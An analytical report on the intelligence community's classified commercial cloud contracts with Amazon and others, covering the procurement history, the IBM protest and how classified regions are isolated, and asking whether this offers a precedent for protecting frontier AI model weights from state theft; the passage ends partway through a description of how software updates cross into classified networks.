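# Intelligence community commercial cloud contracts as a precedent for state-secured AI compute

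## What is a classified commercial cloud, and what is it supposed to show about AI?

A classified commercial cloud is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs for a government's secret work. The machines and software are largely the same as those the company rents to other customers, but they are separate from its public network, and the people who run them hold government clearances. In the best-known example, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in 2013 to build such a cloud for the US intelligence agencies. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM joined AWS as suppliers under a later contract.

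The arrangement has since become relevant to AI security, which was not its original purpose. A handful of companies now train AI models that hostile states would like to steal. If the US government got a cloud company to build a version of its product secure enough for state secrets, it might be able to protect advanced AI in the same way.

### Renting computers

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network from a large shared pool. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for NIST, the US government's standards institute, sets out its features. Customers can obtain machines without waiting for the provider's staff. The provider shares its equipment among many customers and reassigns it as demand shifts, so each customer can quickly expand or shrink its share. The provider also meters each customer's use. Customers generally do not know which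 machine holds their data, although they may be able to choose the country or the data centre.

Cloud services differ in how much the provider supplies. With infrastructure services, the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer installs its own operating systems and programs. With platform services, the provider also runs the operating systems and supplies programming tools, and the customer brings only its applications. Software services, such as web-based email, deliver the complete program. In all these cases the provider keeps control of the underlying machines. An AI company that trains a model on rented chips is buying infrastructure, while an agency that sends questions to a ready-made model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, is buying something closer to a platform.

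Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. An AWS region contains several "availability zones", each made up of separate data centres with backup power and network links. Customers can keep an always-current copy of their data in another zone of the same region, so that work carries on there if one building fails. They can also copy data to a distant region, with a delay, which gives some protection against the loss of the first. Because a region has its own buildings and equipment, a company can add one for a single class of customer. A classified region is a region of this kind that officials have approved to hold Secret or Top Secret government data and that has no link to the company's public cloud.

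Mell and Grance distinguish the public cloud, open to anyone, from the private cloud, reserved for one organisation, and also describe a "community cloud" for organisations with shared concerns such as security requirements. An outside company may own and run a community cloud, on the customers' premises or elsewhere. The CIA's cloud, which serves all the intelligence agencies, fits that description well. Nextgov's *Daring Deal*, a long account of the contract written shortly before the service opened, called it "a public cloud built on private premises". That phrase is looser, but it captures what the agencies wanted, which was the technology of Amazon's commercial side (its ordinary public business, with its networks, staff and code development) in a place the public could not reach.

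### Secrets and the buildings that hold them

US classification levels depend on how much harm a leak could do. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark information Secret if they could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". A lower level, Confidential, plays little part in the history of these clouds. Officials may classify only information that is owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

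Everything else is unclassified, though some of it is still sensitive. AWS has a separate set of government regions called GovCloud for sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. GovCloud is therefore a government cloud but not a classified one. Companies can blur this distinction when they announce a single figure for all their government regions.

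Intelligence agencies put their most closely held material, such as information that would expose a source or a method of collection, into compartments. This material is officially called Sensitive Compartmented Information. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs to be admitted to a particular compartment to see what is in it.

A classified cloud also needs a particular kind of building. Under *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, allows them to process, store, use or discuss compartmented information only inside an accredited Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. A SCIF may be a single room or a whole building, and it must meet uniform physical and technical requirements. A data centre that processes or stores compartmented intelligence must therefore be a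 SCIF.

Accreditation is a government official's formal decision that a site or system may handle data of a given classification. For a SCIF, the head of an intelligence agency makes this decision or delegates it to a named official, and must ensure that the SCIF is accredited before it is first used. The head may also waive some requirements where there is a documented need, but may delegate that power only to someone other than the accrediting official. Other agencies may use any SCIF that was accredited without a waiver, which suits a data centre that many agencies intend to share.

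The computer systems inside the building need separate approval. AWS says its Top Secret cloud is accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the agencies' rule for information systems, and a NIST catalogue of security controls. The company also advertises "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. The government decides whether to grant accreditation, but the public sees little of the evidence behind that decision.

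The isolation that AWS advertises is usually called an air gap, meaning that the system has no ordinary network connection to the internet or other less trusted networks. The CIA's cloud is still connected to the intelligence agencies' own shared network, and analysts at many agencies log in to it. The gap lies between that network and the outside world, and data and software still have to cross it under controls.

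Classified clouds operate differently from ordinary commercial ones. CoreWeave, a company that rents AI chips to large AI developers, announced in July 2026 that it would work with the defence contractor Leidos to run its platform inside SCIFs. The Next Web's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026) explains that commercial AI clouds have huge shared regions, which customers reach over the open internet, while classified work needs hardware in a cleared facility, cleared staff to run it, and no connection to the public internet. A government therefore cannot rent part of an ordinary region for classified work. According to the same article, clearance holds such projects back because only a limited number of places can legally house an accredited rack of machines.

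### What there is to steal from an AI developer

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. RAND is an American research organisation that has long worked on national security. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers set during training. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. For a frontier model, this occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, with the weights fixed. Every group of chips that answers requests needs a copy of the weights in memory, so a popular model exists in many copies at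 once, often in several data centres. Protecting the weights is therefore a different problem during training, which concentrates a lot of equipment on one job, than during inference, which spreads copies across many machines.

Weights are computer files, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief would get the model without that expense. A thief could also run it unmonitored and get around its safety mechanisms, a danger the Israeli news site ynet raised in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). The developer can refuse dangerous requests, or close the accounts of customers who keep making them, only while the model runs on machines the developer controls.

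The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of these methods' value in terms of the computing power they save. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The paper treats this know-how as an asset separate from the weights and harder to protect. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories.

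Theft of weights is also different from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one and needs only a customer's access to it. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory describes millions of requests since at least late 2024, many sent through intermediaries that hid where they came from. This is good evidence that Chinese firms want the capabilities of American models, but not that anyone has stolen weights.

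In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that both stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights from theft, which is enough to stop criminals but not skilled government hackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives the rating as below level 3. By either account, two of the leading frontier developers lack reliable protection against the attackers that intelligence agencies have to plan for.

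### The argument from precedent

Those agencies already keep secrets on a commercial company's machines, which makes their cloud an obvious model to copy. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The state got a commercial company to build a separate, government-grade copy of its infrastructure.
2. The copy kept pace with the commercial product.
3. The copy stayed secure.
4. Frontier AI compute is similar enough to this infrastructure for the same method to work.

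If all four hold, a government that wants to keep hostile actors from obtaining frontier models already has a method with a track record.

Officials made the case for the first three when the CIA's cloud was new. Explaining why the agencies went to a company, a former intelligence official told Nextgov, "We decided we needed to buy innovation." The agencies could have spent billions on their own cloud, but they wanted to catch up with the pace of commercial technology. Douglas Wolfe, then the CIA's chief information officer, said the flow of new commercial technology was one of the contract's greatest benefits. Company officials said that AWS had made more than 200 incremental improvements in the previous year and that the CIA would be able to adopt any new product AWS introduced. A senior CIA official said the new cloud would be "as safe as or safer than security on our current data centers".

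These were forecasts by people with a stake in the deal, made before the agencies had used the service. They also leave room for interpretation, since a copy might keep pace in its basic services but lag in the newest ones. For AI, even a year's lag could mean guarding models that others have already surpassed. Whether the service is "secure" also depends on the attacker, because a defence that stops an outside hacker may not stop an employee with a password.

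Premise 4 is a comparison, so the history of the CIA's cloud cannot establish it alone. The premise depends on which features made the method work and whether frontier AI shares them. Those features may include size, the number of people whose jobs require access to the secret, and ownership. The intelligence agencies were guarding their own data, while a frontier developer's weights belong to the developer.

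The conclusion can also be more or less ambitious. A modest version would put finished models into classified regions, where they would answer requests from government analysts. A far more demanding version would move the training of new models, and the researchers who do it, into the same secure environment. Success with the first would not prove that the second is feasible. This report tests each of the four premises separately below.

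### Timeline

The dates for AWS's regions are the company's own.

- 2013: The CIA awards AWS the Commercial Cloud Services contract (C2S), worth up to $600 million.
- 2014: AWS opens its first Top Secret region, Top Secret-East.
- 2017: AWS opens its first Secret region.
- November 2020: The CIA awards the successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), to AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. The five will compete for individual orders at levels up to Top Secret, as Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020) reports. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) gives the term as 15 years and the likely value as "tens of billions" of dollars.
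- 2021: AWS opens a second Top Secret region, Top Secret-West, more than 1,000 miles from the first.
- October 2025: AWS (2025) opens a second Secret region, in the western United States.
- November 2025: Amazon announces that it will spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across the Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction to begin in 2026.
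- June 2026: AWS opens its Secret infrastructure to classified work that belongs to defence contractors, with Amazon naming Northrop Grumman as the first user. Amazon also offers intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, through October 2030, for moving more of their work to AWS. On 30 June NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announces a cloud built with AWS for Secret nuclear data.
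- July 2026: CoreWeave and Leidos announce their plan for an AI cloud inside SCIFs. They have yet to sign definitive agreements.

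## What did the CIA buy from Amazon in 2013?

In June 2012 the CIA asked cloud companies to bid for a contract to install a copy of their existing public cloud on government premises, modified where necessary, and operate it there. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears challenges to federal contract awards, described the request in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), its ruling on a protest by the losing bidder, IBM. Judge Thomas Wheeler of the US Court of Federal Claims, who overturned GAO's ruling four months later, called the copy a "custom clone" in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013).

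Without IBM's protest, the public would know very little about the deal. When the trade publication FCW broke the news in March 2013, the CIA would not confirm it. A spokesperson said the agency does not typically disclose its contracts, their value or their scope (FCW, *CIA CTO sheds light on intelligence community's need for cloud*, 2013). The agency first spoke publicly about the purchase at an Amazon event in June 2014 (Nextgov, *CIA CIO Opens Up About Amazon Cloud*, 2014). It also rejected Musgrave's freedom-of-information request for the contract (*Amazon "private cloud" contract*, 2013). The publicly known terms therefore come mainly from the request for bids, the bids and the litigation, and the signed contract may differ in places.

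### Why buy a cloud instead of building one?

In October 2011 Gus Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, said that the clouds the agency had already built served "highly specific workloads" and that it now wanted a general-purpose one. The CIA was also working out how all the intelligence agencies could share computing resources. *CIA Cloud Solving Our Petascale Data Problem* (Hoover, 2011) reports that Hunt was already considering having a company such as Microsoft or Amazon build a copy of its public cloud inside the agencies' firewalls, and that he said the companies were receptive. The request for bids followed less than eight months later.

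Officials have given different reasons for the choice. In 2011 Hunt expected large budget cuts and presented commercial clouds as a way to reduce costs. The former intelligence official whom Nextgov quoted on the need to "buy innovation" gave cost less weight. "Anybody can build a data center," the official said, naming "time to mission and innovation" as the deciding factors. The agencies could have found the money for their own cloud, since their spending on information technology reached $8 billion in 2013, according to budget documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

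Hunt's later account is closer to the official's. In SiliconANGLE's *CIA’s former CTO reveals reasons for the agency’s transition to cloud* (2018), an interview segment that AWS sponsored, Hunt gave four reasons: speed, the analysis of very large data sets, innovation and security. He had already made the security argument in the 2011 speech, where he explained that a cloud runs its work on virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. Staff can keep replacing these with fresh copies, so an intruder never knows which program is running on which physical machine. The CIA could have had the same advantage from a cloud that it built itself.

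Speed and innovation are better arguments for buying. By buying a copy of Amazon's cloud, the CIA could share in the improvements Amazon was making for all its customers, whereas its own engineers would have had to make every improvement to a cloud it built itself.

The intelligence agencies also kept building their own systems. Under the same plan for shared technology, the NSA launched a private cloud in 2013. In Route Fifty's *CIA, NSA see benefits in double-barreled approach to the cloud* (2013), Hunt presented using both private and commercial clouds as a way to avoid the "tyranny of one", meaning dependence on a single provider. But the commercial cloud still had only one supplier. Critics complained that the CIA was relying too heavily on one company, and CIA officials were still responding to that criticism in 2015.

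### Terms and price

The CIA asked for both infrastructure and platform services, so the agencies could manage their own operating systems or leave that to the company. The cloud also had to "auto-scale", which means adding computers to an application when it is busy and releasing them afterwards. Without auto-scaling, a customer has to predict its peak demand and reserve enough machines in advance.

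GAO gives the timetable as 270 days to reach initial operation, a four-year base period for placing orders, and options for three and then two more years. Wheeler describes a five-year initial period with the same options, for ten years in all. The two roughly agree if Wheeler's five years include the 270-day start-up.

Amazon seems to have come close to the demanding 270-day target. It and the CIA started work in earnest in October 2013, after the court ruled. A source in Nextgov's *CIA’s Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014) said the cloud first went online around the beginning of August 2014. That is about ten months, roughly a month over the target if the 270 days began with the ruling.

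Almost every account of the contract gives its value as up to $600 million, but they disagree about the period. GAO's decision ties that maximum to the base period, and a GAO statement in Washington Technology's *IBM wins first round in CIA battle with Amazon* (2013) adds the start-up phase. UPI (2013), repeating FCW's first report, spread the same sum over ten years, and Nextgov later wrote of "up to 10 years". The ceiling works out at about $126 million a year on GAO's version and $60 million on the press version. GAO's version is the better one because GAO had the procurement documents and ruled on them. It also means the total could pass $600 million if the CIA took up the options, as Nextgov's *Inside the IBM/Amazon protest* pointed out.

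The $600 million was a limit on orders and does not show what the agencies spent. Each bidder quoted a fixed price for getting the cloud to initial operation, a minimum that the agencies would commit to for the first year of service after that, and fixed prices for individual services. Beyond the minimum, the agencies would pay for what they used. "We will be paying Amazon just like you do in the public space," said the CIA's Douglas Wolfe in Corbin (2014), *CIA Off and Running With Amazon Web Services*.

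Amazon first invested a good deal of its own money. It owned the hardware, and its engineers maintained it, as they did in the company's public data centres. Wolfe said in February 2015 that the CIA had supplied only concrete pads and electric power, and that AWS "has made a big investment", according to AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (2015). He was defending the award against its critics at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasise Amazon's share. But the guaranteed minimum also suggests that Amazon's investment was large. The CIA included it so that the winner could recover part of its initial spending on infrastructure, and Amazon asked for $25 million, about 4% of the ceiling. If the agencies had been slow to use the cloud, Amazon would have borne much of the loss.

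The company had reasons to accept that risk. *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013) reports that the CIA would be the first AWS customer with the servers on its own premises, although Amazon had until then promoted the public cloud with "near-religious zeal". Analysts put the division's revenue at roughly $3 billion a year, so even at its ceiling the contract would have added only about 4%. The boost to Amazon's reputation was probably worth more. Some corporate buyers still thought of AWS as technology from an online bookseller, and James Staten of the research firm Forrester called the contract "a lighthouse win" that would show other customers the service was safe.

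### How Amazon beat a cheaper bid

Five companies submitted bids by the deadline in July 2012. AT&T and Microsoft then protested the conditions for taking part, and the CIA removed the wording they had challenged. Another bidder withdrew. The CIA kept Amazon, IBM and a third company that the published documents do not name in the final round. It signed with Amazon on 14 February 2013.

The CIA scored the bids as follows. GAO blacked out the proposed prices and guaranteed minimums in its decision, but Wheeler later published them.

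| | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |
| Price as bid | $149.06 million | $64.8 million |
| Minimum payment for the first year of service | $25 million | $39 million |
| Risk of the whole bid | Low | High |
| Live demonstration of the technology | Very good | Marginal |
| Written technical plan | Exceptional | Very good |
| Promised levels of service | Very good | Satisfactory |
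| Plan for managing the work | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Confidence based on earlier work | High | Moderate |
| Security | Pass | Pass |

The evaluated price is a figure for comparing bids. It is the price of the start-up work plus the cost of six sample workloads over the base period, which is why it is so far below $600 million. Amazon's evaluated price was $54 million higher. The CIA official who chose Amazon judged that its technical advantages justified the difference, because they would make the cloud easier to adopt and so bring in more users.

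IBM's "marginal" rating came from concerns about auto-scaling. IBM seemed to say in its final bid that its public cloud could auto-scale only the applications IBM supplied, but the agencies wanted to run their own. IBM promised the full feature in the version it would build for the CIA. The evaluators marked it down anyway because the request required bidders to demonstrate auto-scaling in the cloud they already operated, and GAO found that decision reasonable.

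The first premise of the argument from precedent is that the state got a company to build a government-grade copy of the company's own infrastructure. The CIA did get such a copy, but it required that the original already be working at scale for paying customers. A government could not use this approach to buy a kind of secure facility that no company yet ran commercially.

The risk ratings were also about money. IBM's guaranteed minimum was about twice what the CIA expected to spend with it in the first year, so the government might never have benefited from IBM's low catalogue prices. IBM's terms would also have let it seek to renegotiate after the second year if sales did not exceed the minimum. The deciding official noted that the real price gap was therefore probably smaller than $54 million, though she did not base her decision on that.

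The CIA chose between Amazon and IBM mainly on technology, track record and price. It graded security only as pass or fail, and both companies passed, so the award is not evidence that the CIA thought Amazon's cloud was more secure than IBM's.

### IBM's protest

IBM protested to GAO on 26 February 2013. GAO rejected several of its complaints, including one that the CIA should have marked Amazon down for five outages in its public cloud during 2012. But it upheld two others in June.

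One concerned scenario 5, the fifth of the six sample workloads. Bidders had to price a service that would process 100 terabytes of data on large clusters of machines, working at a "100% duty cycle". All the bidders initially assumed that the machines would run all year. In its final bid, IBM instead priced a single 36-hour run for each order, which made its bid look far cheaper. The CIA calculated that 243 such runs would fit into a year and scaled IBM's price back up to about its original level. GAO accepted that the CIA could insist on a full year, but objected that Amazon had never stated how long one run would take on its machines. The CIA therefore did not know how much processing Amazon's price would buy, and could not tell whether the two companies' prices were comparable.

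The other concerned a clause about computer viruses. After choosing Amazon, the CIA let the company narrow the clause without offering the other bidders the same change. GAO said the CIA had to treat bidders equally and recommended that it reopen the competition.

The CIA agreed and took new bids on 16 August. Amazon had already sued to stop the process, calling IBM's protest "untimely" and "meritless" in a 79-page complaint (FCW, *Amazon rips GAO, IBM in lawsuit over CIA cloud deal*, 2013). It argued that a new round would be an "undeserved windfall" for IBM, which now knew Amazon's price and ratings (Greene, *Amazon.com lawsuit criticizes handling of CIA contract*, 2013).

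Wheeler ruled for Amazon on 7 October and published his full reasons a month later. His main reason was that IBM would not have had a substantial chance of winning even without the alleged error, because its bid was weaker in almost everything but price. A losing bidder has to show that it had such a chance, and Wheeler found that GAO had failed to apply this test. He also found that IBM had complained too late, because it had thought the instructions for scenario 5 unclear before it first bid and should have challenged them then.

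Wheeler accepted the CIA's explanation that it had left speed unspecified in scenario 5 on purpose. The agency wanted each company to propose its own best commercial practice, so it compared the bids on the same duty cycle over the same year. Wheeler also concluded that IBM had deliberately changed its price so that it would gain an advantage if the CIA accepted the low figure and have grounds for a protest if the CIA corrected it. IBM strongly denied this. Wheeler thought that reopening the whole competition was out of proportion to two narrow faults.

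Wheeler's ruling does not change GAO's factual point that the CIA did not know how many runs Amazon's price covered. But given the gap in the technical ratings, a better calculation probably would not have changed the winner.

IBM asked the court to suspend the ruling while the company considered an appeal. The Justice Department replied that more delay would bring "harm to the United States", as WRAL TechWire's *IBM surrenders in fight over Amazon’s $600M CIA contract* (2013) reports. IBM then withdrew its request, though it still maintained that GAO had been right, as FCW's *IBM steps back from CIA deal* (2013) reports.

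### Who would answer for other people's software?

The virus clause is more informative about security than the price dispute. The original clause required the contractor to certify that it would "undertake to ensure" that all software it provided was free of viruses, which covered code that could damage a system or reveal data to unauthorised people. Amazon asked to limit the certification to software that it had both developed and provided, and the two sides recorded that change on 12 February 2013, two days before they signed the contract.

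Amazon's bid included security tools from other companies, the MySQL database and Red Hat's version of the Linux operating system. A fault in any of these could matter as much to the agencies as a fault in Amazon's own code.

The CIA had not noticed the change. Its staff told GAO they had believed Amazon was still certifying everything, and the contracting officer testified that the agency would have objected if it had looked more closely. The CIA then argued that the change made little difference. The cloud still had to meet the intelligence agencies' security rules, which include protection against malicious code, and Amazon's detailed plan for meeting them was part of the contract. GAO replied that Amazon still no longer had to tell the contracting officer immediately about any malicious code.

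Wheeler sided with the CIA and called the clause redundant. The agency had already dropped it from the revised request for the same reason. Wheeler added that the CIA had told bidders they could propose their own commercial terms, and that IBM itself had offered no warranties for third-party software.

That answers IBM's complaint of unfairness, but neither company would vouch for code it had not written. Their reluctance is understandable, since a cloud company uses too much outside software to inspect all of it. The security plan still required Amazon to guard against malicious code, but it did not make Amazon responsible, as the original certification would have, for malicious code in other suppliers' products. For that software, the agencies had to rely on technical controls and their own checks, both when Amazon installed the cloud and whenever an update later moved to the classified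 side.

### What the government kept and what it left to Amazon

The government controlled the site and decided whether to trust it. Corbin reports that the CIA tested Amazon's cloud against what Wolfe called "pretty high security standards", and that Wolfe acknowledged the two staffs' cultures clashed. Every intelligence agency could take part in the accreditation, according to Nextgov, so the launch meant that all of them had in effect vouched for the cloud's security.

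The agencies also controlled access to their data. Analysts needed the proper permissions, administrators could restrict information based on who requested it, and the system logged all activity. But these controls applied to the cloud's users. Amazon's engineers maintained the underlying machines, so the government had to trust some of the company's staff as well as its technology.

Amazon kept control of the design. The CIA specified what the cloud had to do and let Amazon decide how, as the dispute over scenario 5 showed. Amazon also decided what to develop next, and its commercial customers were a far larger market than the intelligence agencies. The agencies could refuse or delay a new service, but they had no obvious power to make Amazon build one.

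They also had no guarantee of getting improvements quickly, at least in the terms that became public. The CIA addressed this when it planned the successor contract, C2E. Its briefing for suppliers, *IC Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) Industry Day* (2019), again allowed 270 days to bring a Top Secret service into operation. But it also proposed that when the agencies considered a new commercial service a priority, the supplier would have three months to make it available at every classification level, or at least to hand over its complete security documentation.

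## How is a classified cloud kept apart from the commercial one?

Amazon's engineers can update an ordinary AWS region over the company's own network. To update a classified region, they first have to get the new software past the barriers that separate that region from the commercial cloud, which helps explain why the CIA wanted a deadline for new services in C2E. The five main barriers are the building, the network, the system of accounts, the vetting of staff and the government's approval, and each deals with a different kind of threat.

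The most detailed public rules cover Secret data. The US Defense Department rates clouds by "Impact Level", and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) lists the security requirements for each level. These requirements apply to any company that offers the department a cloud, including AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The intelligence agencies' own directives govern Top Secret regions, and less of their detail is public.

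### The building

ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets the construction rules for SCIFs, including data centres that handle compartmented intelligence. The rules apply to new buildings, renovations and existing sites, and are meant to keep out intruders and prevent eavesdropping. Adversaries may not need to enter a building to eavesdrop, because they can intercept the electronic emissions that computers give off, as the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, notes.

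Older SCIFs may fall short of these rules. Directive 705, the basic rule on SCIFs, let the agencies keep running the sites they had in 2010 under the requirements that applied when each site was last accredited. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told them to bring every SCIF in the United States up to the directive's requirements by the end of 2028. According to the Security Industry Association, the reason was that the threat to national security had grown substantially.

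Buildings that hold Secret information outside any compartment follow different standards, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME 2024). DISA requires a Level 6 cloud on Defense Department premises to be in a secure room approved for "open storage", where staff may keep classified material without locking it in a safe. AWS says it built its second Secret region to the intelligence agencies' directives, but it does not name Directive 705.

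The rules also cover the rooms where customers use the cloud, because Top Secret data can be stolen from a screen as well as from a server. A defence contractor who wants to use AWS's Top Secret cloud normally has to build a SCIF, get it accredited, install equipment and obtain approval for the network link. AWS says this can take more than three years. That estimate may be too high, because AWS gave it while promoting a partner, Westway, which rents out ready-made rooms in places such as Herndon, Virginia, and St. Louis and promises access within weeks. But it is consistent with the shortage of accredited space that CoreWeave and Leidos face.

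Good physical barriers keep outsiders away from the machines, but they don't stop an attacker who gets in over a network connection or an employee with a pass.

### The network

An ordinary cloud region has two kinds of link to the outside world. Customers use one to reach their programs and data, and the cloud company uses the other to install software, watch for faults and restart machines. Engineers call the systems that do this the management plane. If a government cut only the customers' link to the internet, a hacker who broke into the company's corporate network might still reach the classified machines through the management plane.

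DISA's rules for Level 6 require the whole cloud, including its management plane, to be a "closed self-contained environment". For less sensitive clouds, the agency examines how the management plane connects to the company's corporate network and decides whether the arrangement is acceptable. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which summarises an earlier version of the rules, adds that a Level 6 cloud may connect only to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. Microsoft's Secret cloud, Azure Government Secret, connects directly to SIPRNet.

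The air gap therefore blocks a hacker on the internet and an intruder in the cloud company's offices, but not someone who already has access to SIPRNet, because a Secret cloud has to be reachable from that network to be useful.

Government customers can share machines inside the gap. DISA requires physical separation from everyone outside the federal government, but it accepts separation by software between one Secret project and another. It also warns that shared clouds have weak points, including flaws in the virtualisation software that divides one physical computer among several customers. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can reach the data of another customer on the same computer. At Level 6 that customer is another part of the government, while in a public cloud it could be anyone who pays for the service.

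### The accounts

AWS also uses separate accounts for its classified regions. According to AWS's *Partitions*, every region belongs to exactly one partition, a set of regions with its own copy of the system that checks identities and permissions. A password or digital key from one partition does not work in another, and features that copy data between regions work only within a partition.

AWS's ordinary commercial regions form one partition, its regions in China another and GovCloud a third. AWS says it has further partitions for Secret and Top Secret work. These are probably the two American partitions listed as "aws-iso" and "aws-iso-b" in a file that AWS supplies to programmers. The same file lists a partition for Europe and another with no stated location.

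A partition protects against stolen credentials and some mistakes. Someone who steals a commercial AWS administrator's password cannot use it to log in to a classified region, and a careless employee cannot tick a box that copies a Secret database to a public region in Ohio. But a partition is not an air gap. GovCloud has its own partition, and AWS describes its separation from the commercial regions as "logical", which means that software maintains it.

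At Level 6 the government also controls how the company's administrators log in. They must use a physical token that works with SIPRNet's digital certificate system. DISA operates that system, so the government should be able to cut off an administrator without waiting for the company.

Encryption adds some protection against the company itself. DISA says military customers at every level must be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only the Defense Department controls. An employee who copied a disk would then get only scrambled data. DISA claims only that this increases the work an insider would have to do. Most programs have to decrypt data before they can use it, so encryption protects stored data better than data in use. Where a cloud application does not allow the department to hold the keys, officials have to analyse the risk and decide whether to accept it.

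### The staff

DISA notes that the cloud staff who maintain the machines generally have no permission to see customers' data but could gain access to it through their duties. At Level 6, everyone at the company with access to the systems must therefore be a US citizen.

They also need a background investigation. The minimum is Tier 3, the level for a Secret clearance. Staff whose misconduct could do damage across the government or around the world need the more thorough Tier 5. The company must have at least five people at Tier 5 for higher-level meetings with officials. Cleaners need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort. Microsoft and AWS both say that cleared US citizens operate their classified clouds, but neither says how many.

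DISA issued a newer version of its guide in June 2026. InfusionPoints, a consultancy that helps cloud companies through these assessments, reports in *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) that the new version treats all company staff with access to the systems as administrators. InfusionPoints thinks this could include developers, outside suppliers and on-call engineers. It also reads the new version as limiting the use of escorts, so that a company may escort a repairer through the building, but anyone who logs in, runs commands or gives technical support must be personally eligible.

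These rules apply to people with access, so they can miss a programmer who writes part of AWS's storage service on the commercial side. That programmer may never log in to a classified region, yet the code may end up running there. DISA says it is concerned about people whose work can affect the security of the technology, which could include this programmer, but it wrote its citizenship rule for people with access to the systems or the information. The vetting therefore protects much better against a spy among the operators than against one among the developers.

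### The government's approval

Accreditation makes someone check the other barriers and take responsibility for the result, though it does not itself block an attacker. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, the October 2024 version of Directive 503, sets out the current procedure for the intelligence agencies. A security assessor examines the system and reports to an authorising official, who must be a different person and a government employee. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses, and must explain the decision in writing. Each classification level needs its own evaluation, so approval for Secret work does not carry over to Top Secret.

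The intelligence community's chief information officer oversees the assessment of services that all the agencies share. The assessment includes testing by joint teams and a review of penetration tests, in which authorized hackers try to break in.

The directive describes approval as a decision to accept "a defined level of risk". Officials are supposed to weigh security against cost, schedule and mission needs. Accreditation therefore shows that an official considered a cloud's remaining risks worth taking, but it doesn't guarantee that the cloud is secure. ODNI also warns that when one agency accepts a risk, all the others in effect accept it too, because their systems are connected. Agencies should normally rely on one another's assessments and test only what differs in their own setting. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but if an assessment misses a flaw, several agencies could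 inherit it.

Assessors work from NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. DISA uses the fifth revision, while AWS still cites the fourth on its page about the Top Secret cloud. The page may be out of date. AWS also says its Secret cloud meets an older Defense Department guide. According to Schellman, an audit firm, the department has since split that guide into two documents.

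Level 6 approval requires a cleared data centre, and the government will not clear a company's data centre until there is a contract that requires access to classified information. A company must therefore have such a contract before it can get approval, unless it already runs its cloud in a cleared facility under another contract. It must also have cleared senior managers, or show that it can get them, although InfusionPoints says not every executive needs a clearance. After approval, the cloud is scanned for vulnerabilities every month and assessed every year.

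### How an update gets in

Without updates from outside, a classified cloud would soon be out of date and full of known security holes. Agencies therefore use cross-domain solutions, which are controlled devices or services that pass checked data between networks of different classification.

AWS (2024) describes two types of device for moving data between separate networks. A one-way transfer device, or diode, may consist of a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Because the receiving end has no transmitter, nothing can travel back along the fibre, whatever the software at either end does. A data guard is a hardened computer connected to both networks that checks traffic in both directions against a set of rules.

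AWS runs its own cross-domain service, AWS Diode, for sending data into classified regions. A customer puts a file in ordinary AWS storage and asks the service to deliver it to the classified region. Companies that supply the government can use it too, and it accepts compiled programs as well as documents. This account comes from AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), which AWS now labels as historical. The account covers only customers' files, so AWS may move its own updates in some other way.

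The main stages are probably similar, however. Suppose that a software company has fixed a fault in a database program that an agency runs in AWS's Secret region:

1. The company's programmers write the fix on the commercial side, using computers connected to the internet. They compile it, which turns the readable source code into a program that a machine can run.
2. The company tests the program and scans it for known problems. It would normally also add a digital signature, so that the recipient can detect any later change.
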